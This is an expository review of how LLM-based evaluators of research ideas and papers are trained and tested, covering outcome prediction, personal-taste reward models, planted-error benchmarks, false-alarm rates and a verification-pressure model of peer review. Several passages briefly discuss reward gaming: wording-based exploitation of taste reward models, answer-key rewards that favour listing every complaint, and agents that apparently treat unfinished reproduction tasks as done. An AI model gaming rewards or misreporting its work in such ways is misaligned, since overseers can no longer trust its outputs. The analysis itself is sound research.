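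The labels could still contain shortcuts. Researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones, so a model might learn simply to pick the newer method. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method made little difference, although the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. It also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, which it can't have seen in training.

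Papers rarely report the ideas their authors abandoned, which remains a weakness. Authors may also put more work into their own method than into competing methods, in which case the label partly measures effort.

Later work uses the same kind of target. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments, which had taken more than 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Giving models the findings of earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and new results by 0.27. When the models chose which experiments to run within a fixed budget, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with these findings.

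A developer can also reward a model for an idea's actual result rather than a predicted one. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code, runs the code and returns the result. Training on this reward raised the average result but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas.

The reward formula may be one reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a setup of this kind in which the reward is the trained model's accuracy, or zero if the code fails. Suppose a small adjustment always gives an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious idea gives 0.60 half the time and otherwise fails. The ambitious idea's average reward is 0.30, so training favours the adjustment. But a researcher who can try both and keep the better result would want to include the ambitious idea. Even though accuracy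 is measured perfectly in this example, the training rewards the average result, while the researcher cares about the best one.

Experimental results also don't show whether a question was worth asking. They work best as a measure of ideas in fields like machine learning, where experiments are quick and researchers compare methods on shared benchmarks. Ideas in history can't be scored this way, and testing a medical idea may take ten years.

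### The case for one researcher's taste

If researchers want different things from an idea, there may be no common standard for a model to learn. Suppose half the researchers in a field prefer bold ideas and half prefer safe ones. A model choosing between a bold idea and a safe one can then agree with only half of them. Training on more researchers' judgments doesn't help, because the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. A model of one researcher could in principle match that person every time. That researcher also has to spend months on the project, which gives their preference some authority even if nobody else shares it.

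Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, act on this argument. They took 400 requests for research ideas and had five models write one idea for each request, 2,000 in all. Two PhD researchers each rated every idea from −2 to 2 according to how much they liked it. Three language models also rated the ideas, each standing in for a researcher. Training then had two stages:

1. For each of the five, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict that rater's scores.
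2. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write ideas that this reward model would score highly.

A model trained this way could earn reward through impressive wording alone. To prevent this, another model first rewrites each idea in plain language, removing words like "revolutionary" and any unsupported certainty, and the reward model sees only the rewritten version. The full reward is

reward = predicted taste − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

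A general-purpose model sets the quality penalties. It marks each idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and every point below 4 subtracts 0.25 from the idea's score. An idea with a predicted taste of 1.2 and marks of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4 would lose 1 point for quality and end up with 0.2, if its format and length were fine. The five penalties can total 5 points, while the human rating scale covers 4, so the general-purpose model's marks can outweigh the researcher's taste.

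The neutral rewriting may help, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models standing in for researchers, chose ideas from the full system over ideas from a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, which could be due to chance. Rewriting can't stop a model from earning reward for content that merely appeals to the researcher, such as a favourite technique.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* needs much less data from each person. It scores every proposal on the same six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and learns how much weight each researcher gives them. In simplified form, the preference for proposal A over proposal B is

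preference = w₁ × (difference on criterion 1) + … + w₆ × (difference on criterion 6)

If A is two points more novel and B two points more general, a researcher with weights of 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for generality prefers A by 0.8. A researcher with the opposite weights prefers B by 0.8, even though both accept the same scores. The full method adds rules for cases that fixed weights can't capture.

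The initial weights are general and come from a panel of language models that could see how each project later turned out. Fifteen comparisons then adjust them to the individual researcher. Two of the researchers in the study made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals.

### How much of taste is personal?

Both studies provide some evidence for a common standard. In the study with six criteria, seven quantum-computing researchers each judged ten further pairs. On a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident choices, the personalised model scored 0.693 and the general weights, which used no personal data, scored 0.680. That is a difference of about one comparison out of 70.

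The reward models in *TIGER* show a similar pattern. This is how often they correctly ordered two ideas that a PhD researcher had rated differently:

| Whose preferences | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other PhD researcher | Models trained on the language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

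A model trained on one PhD researcher's judgments predicted the other researcher's judgments almost as well as a model trained on that second researcher did. The two may have similar training, and people from different fields might agree much less. The researchers differed more from the language models than from each other, but this comparison isn't exact because the models trained on the language models' judgments also read a literature review.

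For writing ideas, general quality also seems to matter more than personal taste, at least when Terra is the judge. Terra preferred the full system to a version without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to a version without the taste reward in 51.

One PhD researcher preferred ideas from their own system to ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. Both results could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues also compared the systems with each other, and the language models usually preferred the one trained on their own ratings. They report no such test with people, so it is unknown whether either PhD researcher would prefer their own system to the other's.

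### Copying a researcher's errors

A model trained on one person also learns that person's mistakes. A researcher's rating of an idea can be written as

rating = shared standards + personal values + mistaken beliefs + slips

A researcher's slips, such as misreading a sentence, mostly average out over 2,000 ratings, but mistaken beliefs don't. If a researcher wrongly thinks a certain technique never works, they give every idea that uses it a low rating, and the model learns this as part of their taste. With labels from many people, the mistakes they don't share would partly cancel out.

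Tests of personal models can't detect the problem, because they use the researcher's own preferences as the ground truth. The highly cited scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues may be an example. Their reluctance to pursue AI-generated hypotheses may be a reasonable preference or a prejudice, and a model of their choices would learn it either way.

A model could copy only researchers with good judgment, but they are hard to identify. When Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate of the five experts on each topic, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 60.0%. However, they chose these experts using the same pairs on which they measured accuracy, and each topic had only about nine pairs. The best of five people tossing coins independently would get about 69% of nine pairs right on average. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that any of these experts could predict results better than chance.

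Models that copy existing taste may also keep proposing what researchers already like. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead search for ideas that are coherent but that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks. One model estimates whether a combination of blocks could form a coherent paper, and another estimates how likely researchers are to think of it. Human raters scored the resulting ideas about as highly as those of the best ordinary language model, and the ideas were more varied. But the estimate of coherence still comes from published papers, so some of the field's habits remain.

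Experiments could separate some errors from taste. If a researcher prefers an idea because they expect it to work, running it can show that they were wrong, but it can't if they prefer the idea because they care about the question. A developer could therefore train a model on experimental results to predict what would happen, and ask the researcher only how valuable each outcome would be. Raters would have to judge the likely outcome and its value separately, because a single score from −2 to 2 combines them.

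## Known errors as the answer key

A proof with an invalid step stays invalid however highly reviewers rate the paper, so known errors can serve as ground truth without anyone judging the paper's overall quality. Researchers plant errors in papers, or find papers with confirmed errors, and count how often an LLM evaluator notices them. This method works well for measuring whether a model catches particular mistakes, but less well for measuring false alarms, and it doesn't measure whether a paper is worth publishing.

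### How researchers make the errors

In 2023, Liu and Shah created 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 found the error in seven of them, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds that GPT-4 did worse when asked for a general review than when told to look for errors. A missed error can therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model's ability.

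Real errors are harder to collect. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, but the withdrawal notes often don't specify what was wrong. Xi and colleagues describe another dataset in which people identified 91 errors in 83 papers. This approach gives definite labels but takes a lot of work.

Xi and colleagues automated the process instead. They collected 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025 and first posted after January of that year, so that models were less likely to have seen the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 then rewrote passages to invalidate one of a paper's key claims. Several filters removed trivial changes, leaving 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Each tested model listed the passages most likely to contain an error, and got credit if the altered passage was among its first three or first ten.

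| Model | Found in first 3 passages | Found in first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the errors but came last with ten passages, so a model that can write subtle errors can't necessarily find them.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, wanted to control how serious each error was. When they let a model rewrite random sentences, it sometimes contradicted the abstract and sometimes a minor detail of the implementation. They therefore used a more structured method on 257 papers from five AI conferences:

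1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a graph, in which claims, evidence, methods and other points are linked to the points they support.
2. Each point got a distance from the nearest main claim. A main claim has distance 0, evidence that directly supports it has distance 1, and so on.
3. For every distance that occurred in a paper, a model rewrote one point so that it contradicted the rest of the text. Each contradiction went into its own copy of the paper, which produced 1,164 altered copies.
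4. A reviewing system reviewed each copy. OpenAI's o3 model then compared the review with the original and altered paragraphs and decided whether the review had identified the contradiction.

The reviewing systems found fewer contradictions at greater distances, which suggests that the distances do measure seriousness to some extent.

### What the models find

The scores in *FLAWS* come from 2025 models, and newer ones often do better, though not on every kind of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. In one set of results from free-form reviews, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 53.3%. Both found around 80% of one type of error but about a fifth of another. Two open models tuned for machine-learning reviews found less than 3% of the errors even in machine-learning papers, perhaps because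 imitating human reviews doesn't teach a model to check a paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30; together they caught 93. Pooling helps more here than with scores, because a planted error counts as found even if only one system notices it. But the pooled list also includes every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

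In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. An inserted mistake usually clashes with something else in the paper, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should be there. Similarly, *PaperAnchor* (2026) found that deleting five numbers from a paper lowered its score slightly less than making them wrong, for all three models it tested. When *PaperAnchor* removed the experiments and every table, the largest model, Opus, took off about 6 points out of 100, and the smallest, Haiku, took off none.

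Even making the five numbers wrong lowered a paper's score by less than 3.5 points, although more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the models detect the errors but barely lower the score. That may be too generous, because a model that repeats a wrong value in its review's summary may not have detected the error. Either way, a model's score is a poor indicator of whether a paper's numbers are consistent. This matters for systems that revise a paper automatically and keep any change that raises the score.

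### Models and human reviewers on clinical trials

In a study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and posted on the medical preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, fifteen models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors in papers on clinical trials, while human reviewers found about 27%, according to the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna found 94% and 86%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

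Rust's team used two sets of papers. The first came from an experiment published in 2008, in which 607 human reviewers looked for errors. Since models might have memorised papers that old, the second set consisted of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it. Using judges from the same developer as the winner isn't ideal, but an answer key leaves them much less room for favouritism than asking them which review is better.

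The human figure apparently comes from the 2008 experiment, so it describes reviewers from almost two decades ago. It may also understate what they noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others, while fatigue does not limit how many a model lists. But other evidence also suggests that people miss many flaws. In their study of ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

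### Four models and 200 published articles

High detection rates are easy to achieve by objecting to everything, so a test also has to measure how an evaluator treats papers without serious flaws. Medical researchers use two figures for this:

sensitivity = flawed papers that the evaluator flags / all flawed papers

specificity = sound papers that the evaluator passes / all sound papers

An evaluator that flags every paper has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

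Hamroun tried to measure both. The 200 articles appeared in 2026 in 20 journals in general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The four models, two proprietary and two open, together wrote 800 reviews, of which 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, suited to its field, and had the models review the articles again.

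| | Lowest of the four models | Highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended major revision or rejection of the original | 17.5% | 100% |
| Specificity, if every original was sound | 0% | 82.5% |
| Sensitivity (found the planted flaw) | 17.0% | 60.5% |

Together, the four models passed the original article in only 195 of 800 reviews, which would give a specificity of 24.4%. Hamroun concludes that the models are too harsh on good papers and too likely to miss real flaws.

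Even a model with the best figure in each row would raise many false alarms. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 have a serious flaw. With a sensitivity of 60.5% and a specificity of 82.5%, the model would flag about 61 of the flawed papers and about 158 of the 900 sound ones. Only 28% of the flagged papers would have a serious flaw. That share is low because sound papers outnumber flawed ones nine to one, and it would be lower if serious flaws were rarer.

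The two figures use different criteria, though. Hamroun's sensitivity counts reviews that identified the planted flaw, while the specificity is based on the overall recommendation. If sensitivity were also based on recommendations, the model that recommended major revision or rejection for every original could score 100% without noticing any planted flaws.

### Does publication prove that a paper was sound?

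The specificity figures depend on the assumption that a paper in a leading journal needed no major revision. Hamroun calls publication there the closest thing the current system has to a gold standard, but it is still a human judgment. An editor may publish an important paper despite weaknesses that a reasonable reviewer would want fixed. Reviewers also miss errors. If three reviewers each independently had a 27% chance of finding a given error, as in the clinical-trial comparison, all three would miss it 39% of the time. Reviewers at leading journals may do better than that, but they surely still miss some errors.

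Audits of published work have found serious problems, so publication doesn't guarantee that a study is sound. In *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, Jané and Mvududu (2026) describe their project Audit Clinical Evidence, whose first two audits reported 139 violations of research integrity in published trials. Twenty-six clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials. Two audits aren't enough to show how common such problems are, and the trials may not have appeared in journals like Hamroun's.

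So some of the 605 harsh recommendations may have been right, but the models can't all have been right. The harshest model recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 articles, and the most lenient did so for 35. If each article has a right answer, one of these two models was wrong on each of the 165 articles they disagreed about. At least one of them was therefore wrong on 83 or more articles, however many actually needed major revision.

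The sensitivity figures are more reliable, because Hamroun knew exactly which flaw had been added. The same design could also test the recommendations better. If a model recommends minor revision for the original and rejection for the altered copy, the planted flaw probably caused the change, even if the original had problems of its own. A model that gives both copies the same recommendation would get no credit for being right about one of them. Goldberg and colleagues used a similar comparison when they padded reviews with useless text.

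### Someone has to rule on the false alarms

When a model reports an error that nobody planted, the error may be real or the model may be wrong. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) prompted three open models to judge whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three flagged most articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every one. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the reported errors were false and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for the checkers to be sure about.

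Judging complex claims like these takes a specialist, and in the study of *Nature*-family papers, two specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect. With an answer key, we can therefore count the errors a model finds without relying on opinion, but counting its false alarms still depends on opinion. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 finds the planted error in about 39% of papers when it lists ten passages in each. For every 100 papers, that leaves more than 900 other passages to judge, and some may contain genuine errors even though ICML had accepted all the papers.

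The problem becomes more serious when a developer trains a model on known errors. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) reports that such training can make small models competitive at detecting them. But if a model earns a point for each planted error and loses nothing for false claims, it scores highest by listing every possible complaint. If it loses a point for every claim that isn't in the answer key, it learns not to report real errors that the original authors made. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce the risk of penalizing a model for pointing out a genuine mistake.

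Checking the detections is easier. Teo and colleagues tested their judge, o3, on papers without a planted contradiction, and it correctly gave no credit 99.9% of the time. When a review by their own system had really found the contradiction, o3 recognised this 86.8% of the time. If *d* is the true detection rate, o3 should therefore report

reported rate = 0.868 × d + 0.001 × (1 − d)

A reported rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 58%, so the judge makes models look somewhat worse than they are. That is safer than making them look better, but the judge's accuracy may differ for reviews by other systems.

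### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one because it doesn't fit its surroundings. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions. The raters thought 34% didn't flow properly from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewing system with web access could also find the original paper and compare the two versions, which would reveal the error without any scientific judgment.

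Real errors are often consistent with the rest of the paper. An author who misunderstands a statistical test will probably describe it wrongly in the methods, report the wrong result in the table and draw the wrong conclusion from it. No two passages contradict each other, so a reader has to know the test to see the problem. A model that does well on planted contradictions may be good at comparing passages and still miss this kind of mistake.

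Planted errors can also be harder than typical real ones, since benchmark makers decide how subtle they are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, most systems' detection rates rose as the errors became more blatant. The gap between 39% in *FLAWS* and 99% in the clinical-trial study may therefore reflect easier errors as well as a year of progress. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. If models both write and look for the errors, a benchmark may also leave out mistakes that no model would generate.

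### A paper without errors can still be worthless

An evaluator aligned only to known errors has no basis for judging whether a correct result is important. If a study measured the average word length in a thousand shopping lists without error, the evaluator would have no grounds to oppose its publication or to rank it below an error-free trial of a new vaccine.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, found a similar division in finance. They had GPT-4o judge papers presented at two major finance meetings in 2024, then checked which appeared in the top three finance journals over the next two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. This relationship came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition. Its judgments of originality and significance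 did not predict publication, and giving it a guide that stressed importance didn't help. The division also held for accounting papers and for GPT-5.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it matters, and that journals should leave judgments of importance to people. The evidence that models can check correctness is weaker than it sounds, because this study, too, uses publication as the ground truth. GPT-4o's judgments of correctness predicted what the journals would publish, but some of those judgments may still have been wrong. Planting errors in the same finance papers and checking whether GPT-4o finds them would test its judgments directly.

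## A proposal to reward checking instead of matching scores

Real submissions have no answer key, unlike papers with planted errors. You and colleagues propose that AI reviewers should check a paper's claims themselves, for instance by rerunning its code. They also propose that developers should judge these tools by the evidence the tools produce, not by how closely they match human reviewers' scores. They support the proposal with a mathematical model in which more checking makes scores follow quality more closely and gives authors more reason to do careful work.

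The argument depends on the checks being reliable. Current AI models are good at rerunning working code and at spotting mismatches between a paper and its code, but they usually fail to reproduce a result from the paper alone.

### How checking ties scores to quality

In the model, every paper has a latent quality T. Reviewers who verify a paper give it a score of T. Reviewers who don't verify it rely on outward signs, such as a benchmark gain or a polished presentation, and give it T + Δ, where Δ is the proxy error. This error averages zero across papers and is unrelated to T. If q is the verification rate, the score is

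S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ) = T + (1 − q)Δ

The error therefore matters less the more often reviewers verify claims. You and colleagues call the correlation between S and T truth-coupling, written ρ. It also depends on the noise ratio r, which is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality, Var(Δ)/Var(T). The derivation takes three steps:

1. Since Δ is unrelated to T, the covariance of S and T is Var(T).
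2. The variance of the score is Var(T) + (1 − q)²Var(Δ), or Var(T) × (1 + (1 − q)²r).
3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives ρ = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2).

If reviewers verify half the claims and the error varies four times as much as quality does (q = 0.5, r = 4), truth-coupling is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

However, this formula doesn't match the verbal description of the model. You and colleagues write that reviewers verify a paper with probability q, so a paper's score should be either T or T + Δ. In the formula, every score is instead a weighted average of the two. If reviewers either verify a paper or don't, a share 1 − q of the papers has the full error. This adds (1 − q)Var(Δ) to the variance of the scores, without the square, and the result is

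ρ = (1 + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2)

For the same example, this gives 0.58. More checking still improves truth-coupling, but the gain comes later:

| Verification rate (r = 4) | Weighted average | Each paper verified or not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To reach a truth-coupling of 0.9, a conference would have to verify 76% of papers under the first formula and 94% under the second. The first formula may suit a conference whose reviewers check part of every paper, while the second suits one that checks some papers thoroughly and others not at all.

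### Why the verification rate falls

You and colleagues define verification pressure as

Λ = R × C / B

where R is the number of claims a venue receives in a given period, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and B is how much checking the community can do in that period. If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can verify everything. Above that, they can verify only a share 1/Λ.

The cost C is the resources one check takes, divided by how decisive the check is, rated from 0 to 1. Checking a long proof may take months, but it usually settles whether the proof is correct. Simulating a wireless network takes few resources, but it settles little if real networks behave differently.

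Suppose a conference receives 1,000 claims, and each check takes ten hours and has a decisiveness of 0.5. Decisive evidence then takes 20 hours per claim. With 10,000 reviewer hours available, Λ is 2 and reviewers can verify half the claims. If AI writing tools double the number of claims, Λ rises to 4 and the verification rate falls to 25%. With r = 4, truth-coupling falls from 0.58 to 0.50 according to the second formula.

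The noise ratio can also get worse as a field matures. Real improvements tend to become smaller, so papers differ less in quality and the same errors matter more.

### Goodhart's law in peer review

Authors can also increase the noise ratio by trying many versions of a method and reporting only the one with the highest benchmark score. You et al. model a case in which most changes bring tiny gains and a few bring very large gains that may disappear when the experiment is rerun. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, which is one plausible setting, trying 1,000 versions instead of ten makes the typical reported gain about 4.6 times as large. The reported gains also vary more between papers, so the proxy error grows.

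Other ways of raising a score require no experiments, such as the stylistic rewriting that Baumann et al. call "paper laundering". You et al. also cite a NeurIPS 2024 experiment in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a submission checklist, and authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications.

To show how this affects research itself, You and colleagues add a model of an author's effort. The author spends a share e of their effort on work that would survive a careful check, and the rest on appearances. Their payoff is

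f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f(e), the return on truthful work, grows more slowly as e increases, and γ is the return on appearances when nobody checks. The author shifts effort towards truth until its marginal return, f′(e), falls to (1 − q)γ. If (1 − q)γ is at least as large as the initial marginal return, f′(0), the author does no truthful work and e is zero.

If f(e) = ln(1 + e) and γ = 2, the marginal return on truth is 1/(1 + e), which starts at 1. At a verification rate of 0.75, the author puts all their effort into truth. At 0.6, the return on appearances is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and solving 1/(1 + e) = 0.8 gives an effort on truth of 0.25. At 0.5, the return on appearances reaches 1 and effort on truth falls to zero. If a better writing tool raised γ to 2.5, effort on truth would be zero even at a verification rate of 0.6.

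The noise ratio does not appear in this condition. With r = 0.1 and q = 0.5, truth-coupling is about 0.98, even though the author in the example has stopped investing in truth. You et al. conclude that a venue can look healthy long after its incentives have failed. Correlation also measures only how well scores track differences between papers, so it would stay the same if every paper got equally worse. They therefore want venues to reduce verification pressure as well as monitor truth-coupling.

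The effort model shows that such a collapse is possible, but not that it is close. You et al. don't estimate f or γ from data, and the author in their model cares only about the score. Real researchers may also want to be right, or fear that a colleague will later find a mistake.

### What a checking tool would do

You and colleagues give the example of a paper that reports a gain of 0.5% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. A model that imitates reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and complain about missing citations. They would rather have tools that produce evidence reviewers can inspect:

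- A claim–evidence map links each main claim to the table, proof or code that supports it.
- A short rerun of the code, which they call a smoke test, looks for common faults such as a badly configured baseline or test data that leaked into training.
- A variance audit repeats the experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance elements.
- A stress test changes the data or conditions to see whether the result survives, or searches for counterexamples to a theoretical claim.

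A variance audit could show whether the gain in the ImageNet example is more than luck. Suppose the gain is 0.5 percentage points and accuracy typically varies by 0.4 points between runs. The difference between one run of the new method and one of the old then typically varies by about 0.57 points, so the gain could easily be luck. With ten runs of each, the difference between their averages typically varies by only about 0.18 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing.

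You et al. also want authors to name one primary claim and explain how to verify it. Reviewers would first check that the main claims come with code, data or proofs, and only papers that passed would get a full review. The venue would then thoroughly audit a random sample of accepted papers.

Random audits could work even if they are rare, as long as the penalty for failing one is large. In the effort example with q = 0.5, suppose the venue audits 5% of papers, and an audit deducts 4 points for each unit of effort the author spent on appearances. The return on appearances falls from 1 to 0.8, and truthful effort recovers to 0.25. But You and colleagues also want audits to be corrective, not punitive, with the results published as addenda. If an addendum does little harm to an author's reputation, a 5% chance of one won't do much to deter authors from spending effort on appearances.

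For training, You et al. propose choosing the checks that maximise truth-coupling minus a penalty for cost. A developer can't compute this directly because nobody observes T, so they suggest using audits to estimate the noise ratio, r. The variance of the gains found in reruns serves as an estimate of Var(T), and the variance of the difference between reported and rerun gains as an estimate of Var(Δ). If these are 4 and 16, r is 4. But if the reruns have an error variance of 1, the true figures are 3 and 15 and r is 5, so noisy audits would make the original scores look better than they are.

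### How well models can check papers

How well AI models reproduce results depends heavily on what the authors released. In *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark of computational reproducibility, models rerun released code that is known to work. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 100% for the best system and 97.4% for the next four.

Ordinary papers are harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, each with one result to reproduce and a computing budget. These were the best results for each type of release:

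| What the authors released | What the model had to do | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model as well | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

Three of the four models had open weights, and none was among the strongest available, so these figures probably understate what AI can do. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that the models often abandoned the task early or wrongly treated it as finished.

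Stronger models also struggle outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) contains 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and most of the tasks need specialised scientific software. The best model, GPT-6-Astra, fully reproduced 13 of them, and 71 were not reproduced by any model. GPT-6-Astra earned 73% of the credit for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but only 53% for showing that the results supported the claim. *PRBench* (2026) tested systems in physics earlier in the year and found no complete reproduction by any of them.

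A successful reproduction is much better evidence about a paper than a failed one. Experts had reproduced every result in *PAPERBENCHX* before the tests began, but even the best model failed on 80 of the 93 papers. An AI reviewer using that model would have been wrong about those 80 if it had treated its own failure as evidence against a paper.

Comparing a paper with its code is more promising, because a person can quickly check each reported mismatch. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language model audit 100 papers. The model reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of its findings and considered only 1.7% incorrect, or 10.0% when trivial findings were also counted.

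Models also miss many mismatches between papers and their code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies from reproduction studies and from problems users had reported in code repositories. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper never mentioned, since code contains many details that a paper can reasonably leave out.

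Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that missed discrepancies create false assurance. Suppose 30% of papers have a serious mismatch, and a tool detects 47% of these and never raises a false alarm. Among the papers it passes, 19% still have a serious mismatch. The tool is useful but falls far short of the perfect verification in the model. Newer systems may do better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the work among several AI agents and report improvements in recall and precision of up to 22.8%. Running the code also helps. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited papers written by AI agents and found that inspecting the code without running it caught every inconsistent paper but raised many false alarms. A system that also ran the code better balanced catching inconsistencies with avoiding false alarms.

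*FactReview* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that such tools can increase checking capacity. Its system searches the literature, checks derivations and runs available code. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used it found more issues in 74.1% less time. If that saving applied to all verification, reviewers could check almost four times as many claims, which would nearly offset a verification pressure of 4. The system classified 79.2% of claims correctly across 300 papers, so reviewers would still have to check its work.

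### What it costs to check a conference

Two projects tried to check ICML 2026 papers on a large scale. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Some of the problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and authors have begun to correct their papers.

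The other project came from SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan. According to Huxiu's Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI finished trying to reproduce 105 of the papers that ICML had selected for talks, and it reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Many of the failures don't show that a claim was false, because SAI hadn't run the experiment, had stopped it early or lacked the hardware for it. When SAI excluded those experiments, the median share of a paper's claims that it reproduced rose from 28–30% to 42–50%.

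SAI estimated that the median cost of fully rerunning one of these papers would be $8,900. Seventeen would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million, so the average must be at least about $36,000.

At $36,000 per paper, fully rerunning 20,000 submissions would cost more than $700 million, although papers chosen for talks may need more computing than most. Auditing a random 1% of 6,000 accepted papers would cost about $2 million. So random audits and small tests are the realistic parts of the proposal for expensive experiments. People also need a reason to do this work. NeurIPS 2026 has made reproduction studies an official track and accepted 16 papers for it, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

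### Three objections and the replies

You et al. discuss three opposing views. One is that reviewers' scores are the best labels available when a conference has to decide, so imitating them is a practical way to save time. They reply that the scores come from the same overloaded system that needs repair. A model that matches them learns to rely on the same outward signs as reviewers and does not increase the verification rate.

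That reply is weaker than it looks, because training on many scores can average out reviewers' individual errors. By the second formula, with q = 0.5, reducing the noise ratio from 4 to 1 raises truth-coupling from 0.58 to 0.82. Without that reduction, reviewers would have to verify 88% of papers to match that. You et al. acknowledge that imitation can reduce the noise ratio if the training scores are good. Their stronger argument is about incentives, since authors can test their papers on a predictable scorer and revise until the score rises. The results on paper laundering support this argument.

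Others would keep AI out of peer review entirely because of confidentiality, hidden biases and automated reviews that only look thorough. You et al. take these risks seriously but consider abstention "a strategy for certain defeat", because claims are multiplying while human reviewing time is not. In their own model, however, a venue can also reduce R by limiting submissions, or reduce C by requiring authors to release working code, and neither requires AI reviewers. The case for AI is that it might increase capacity by more than these measures could.

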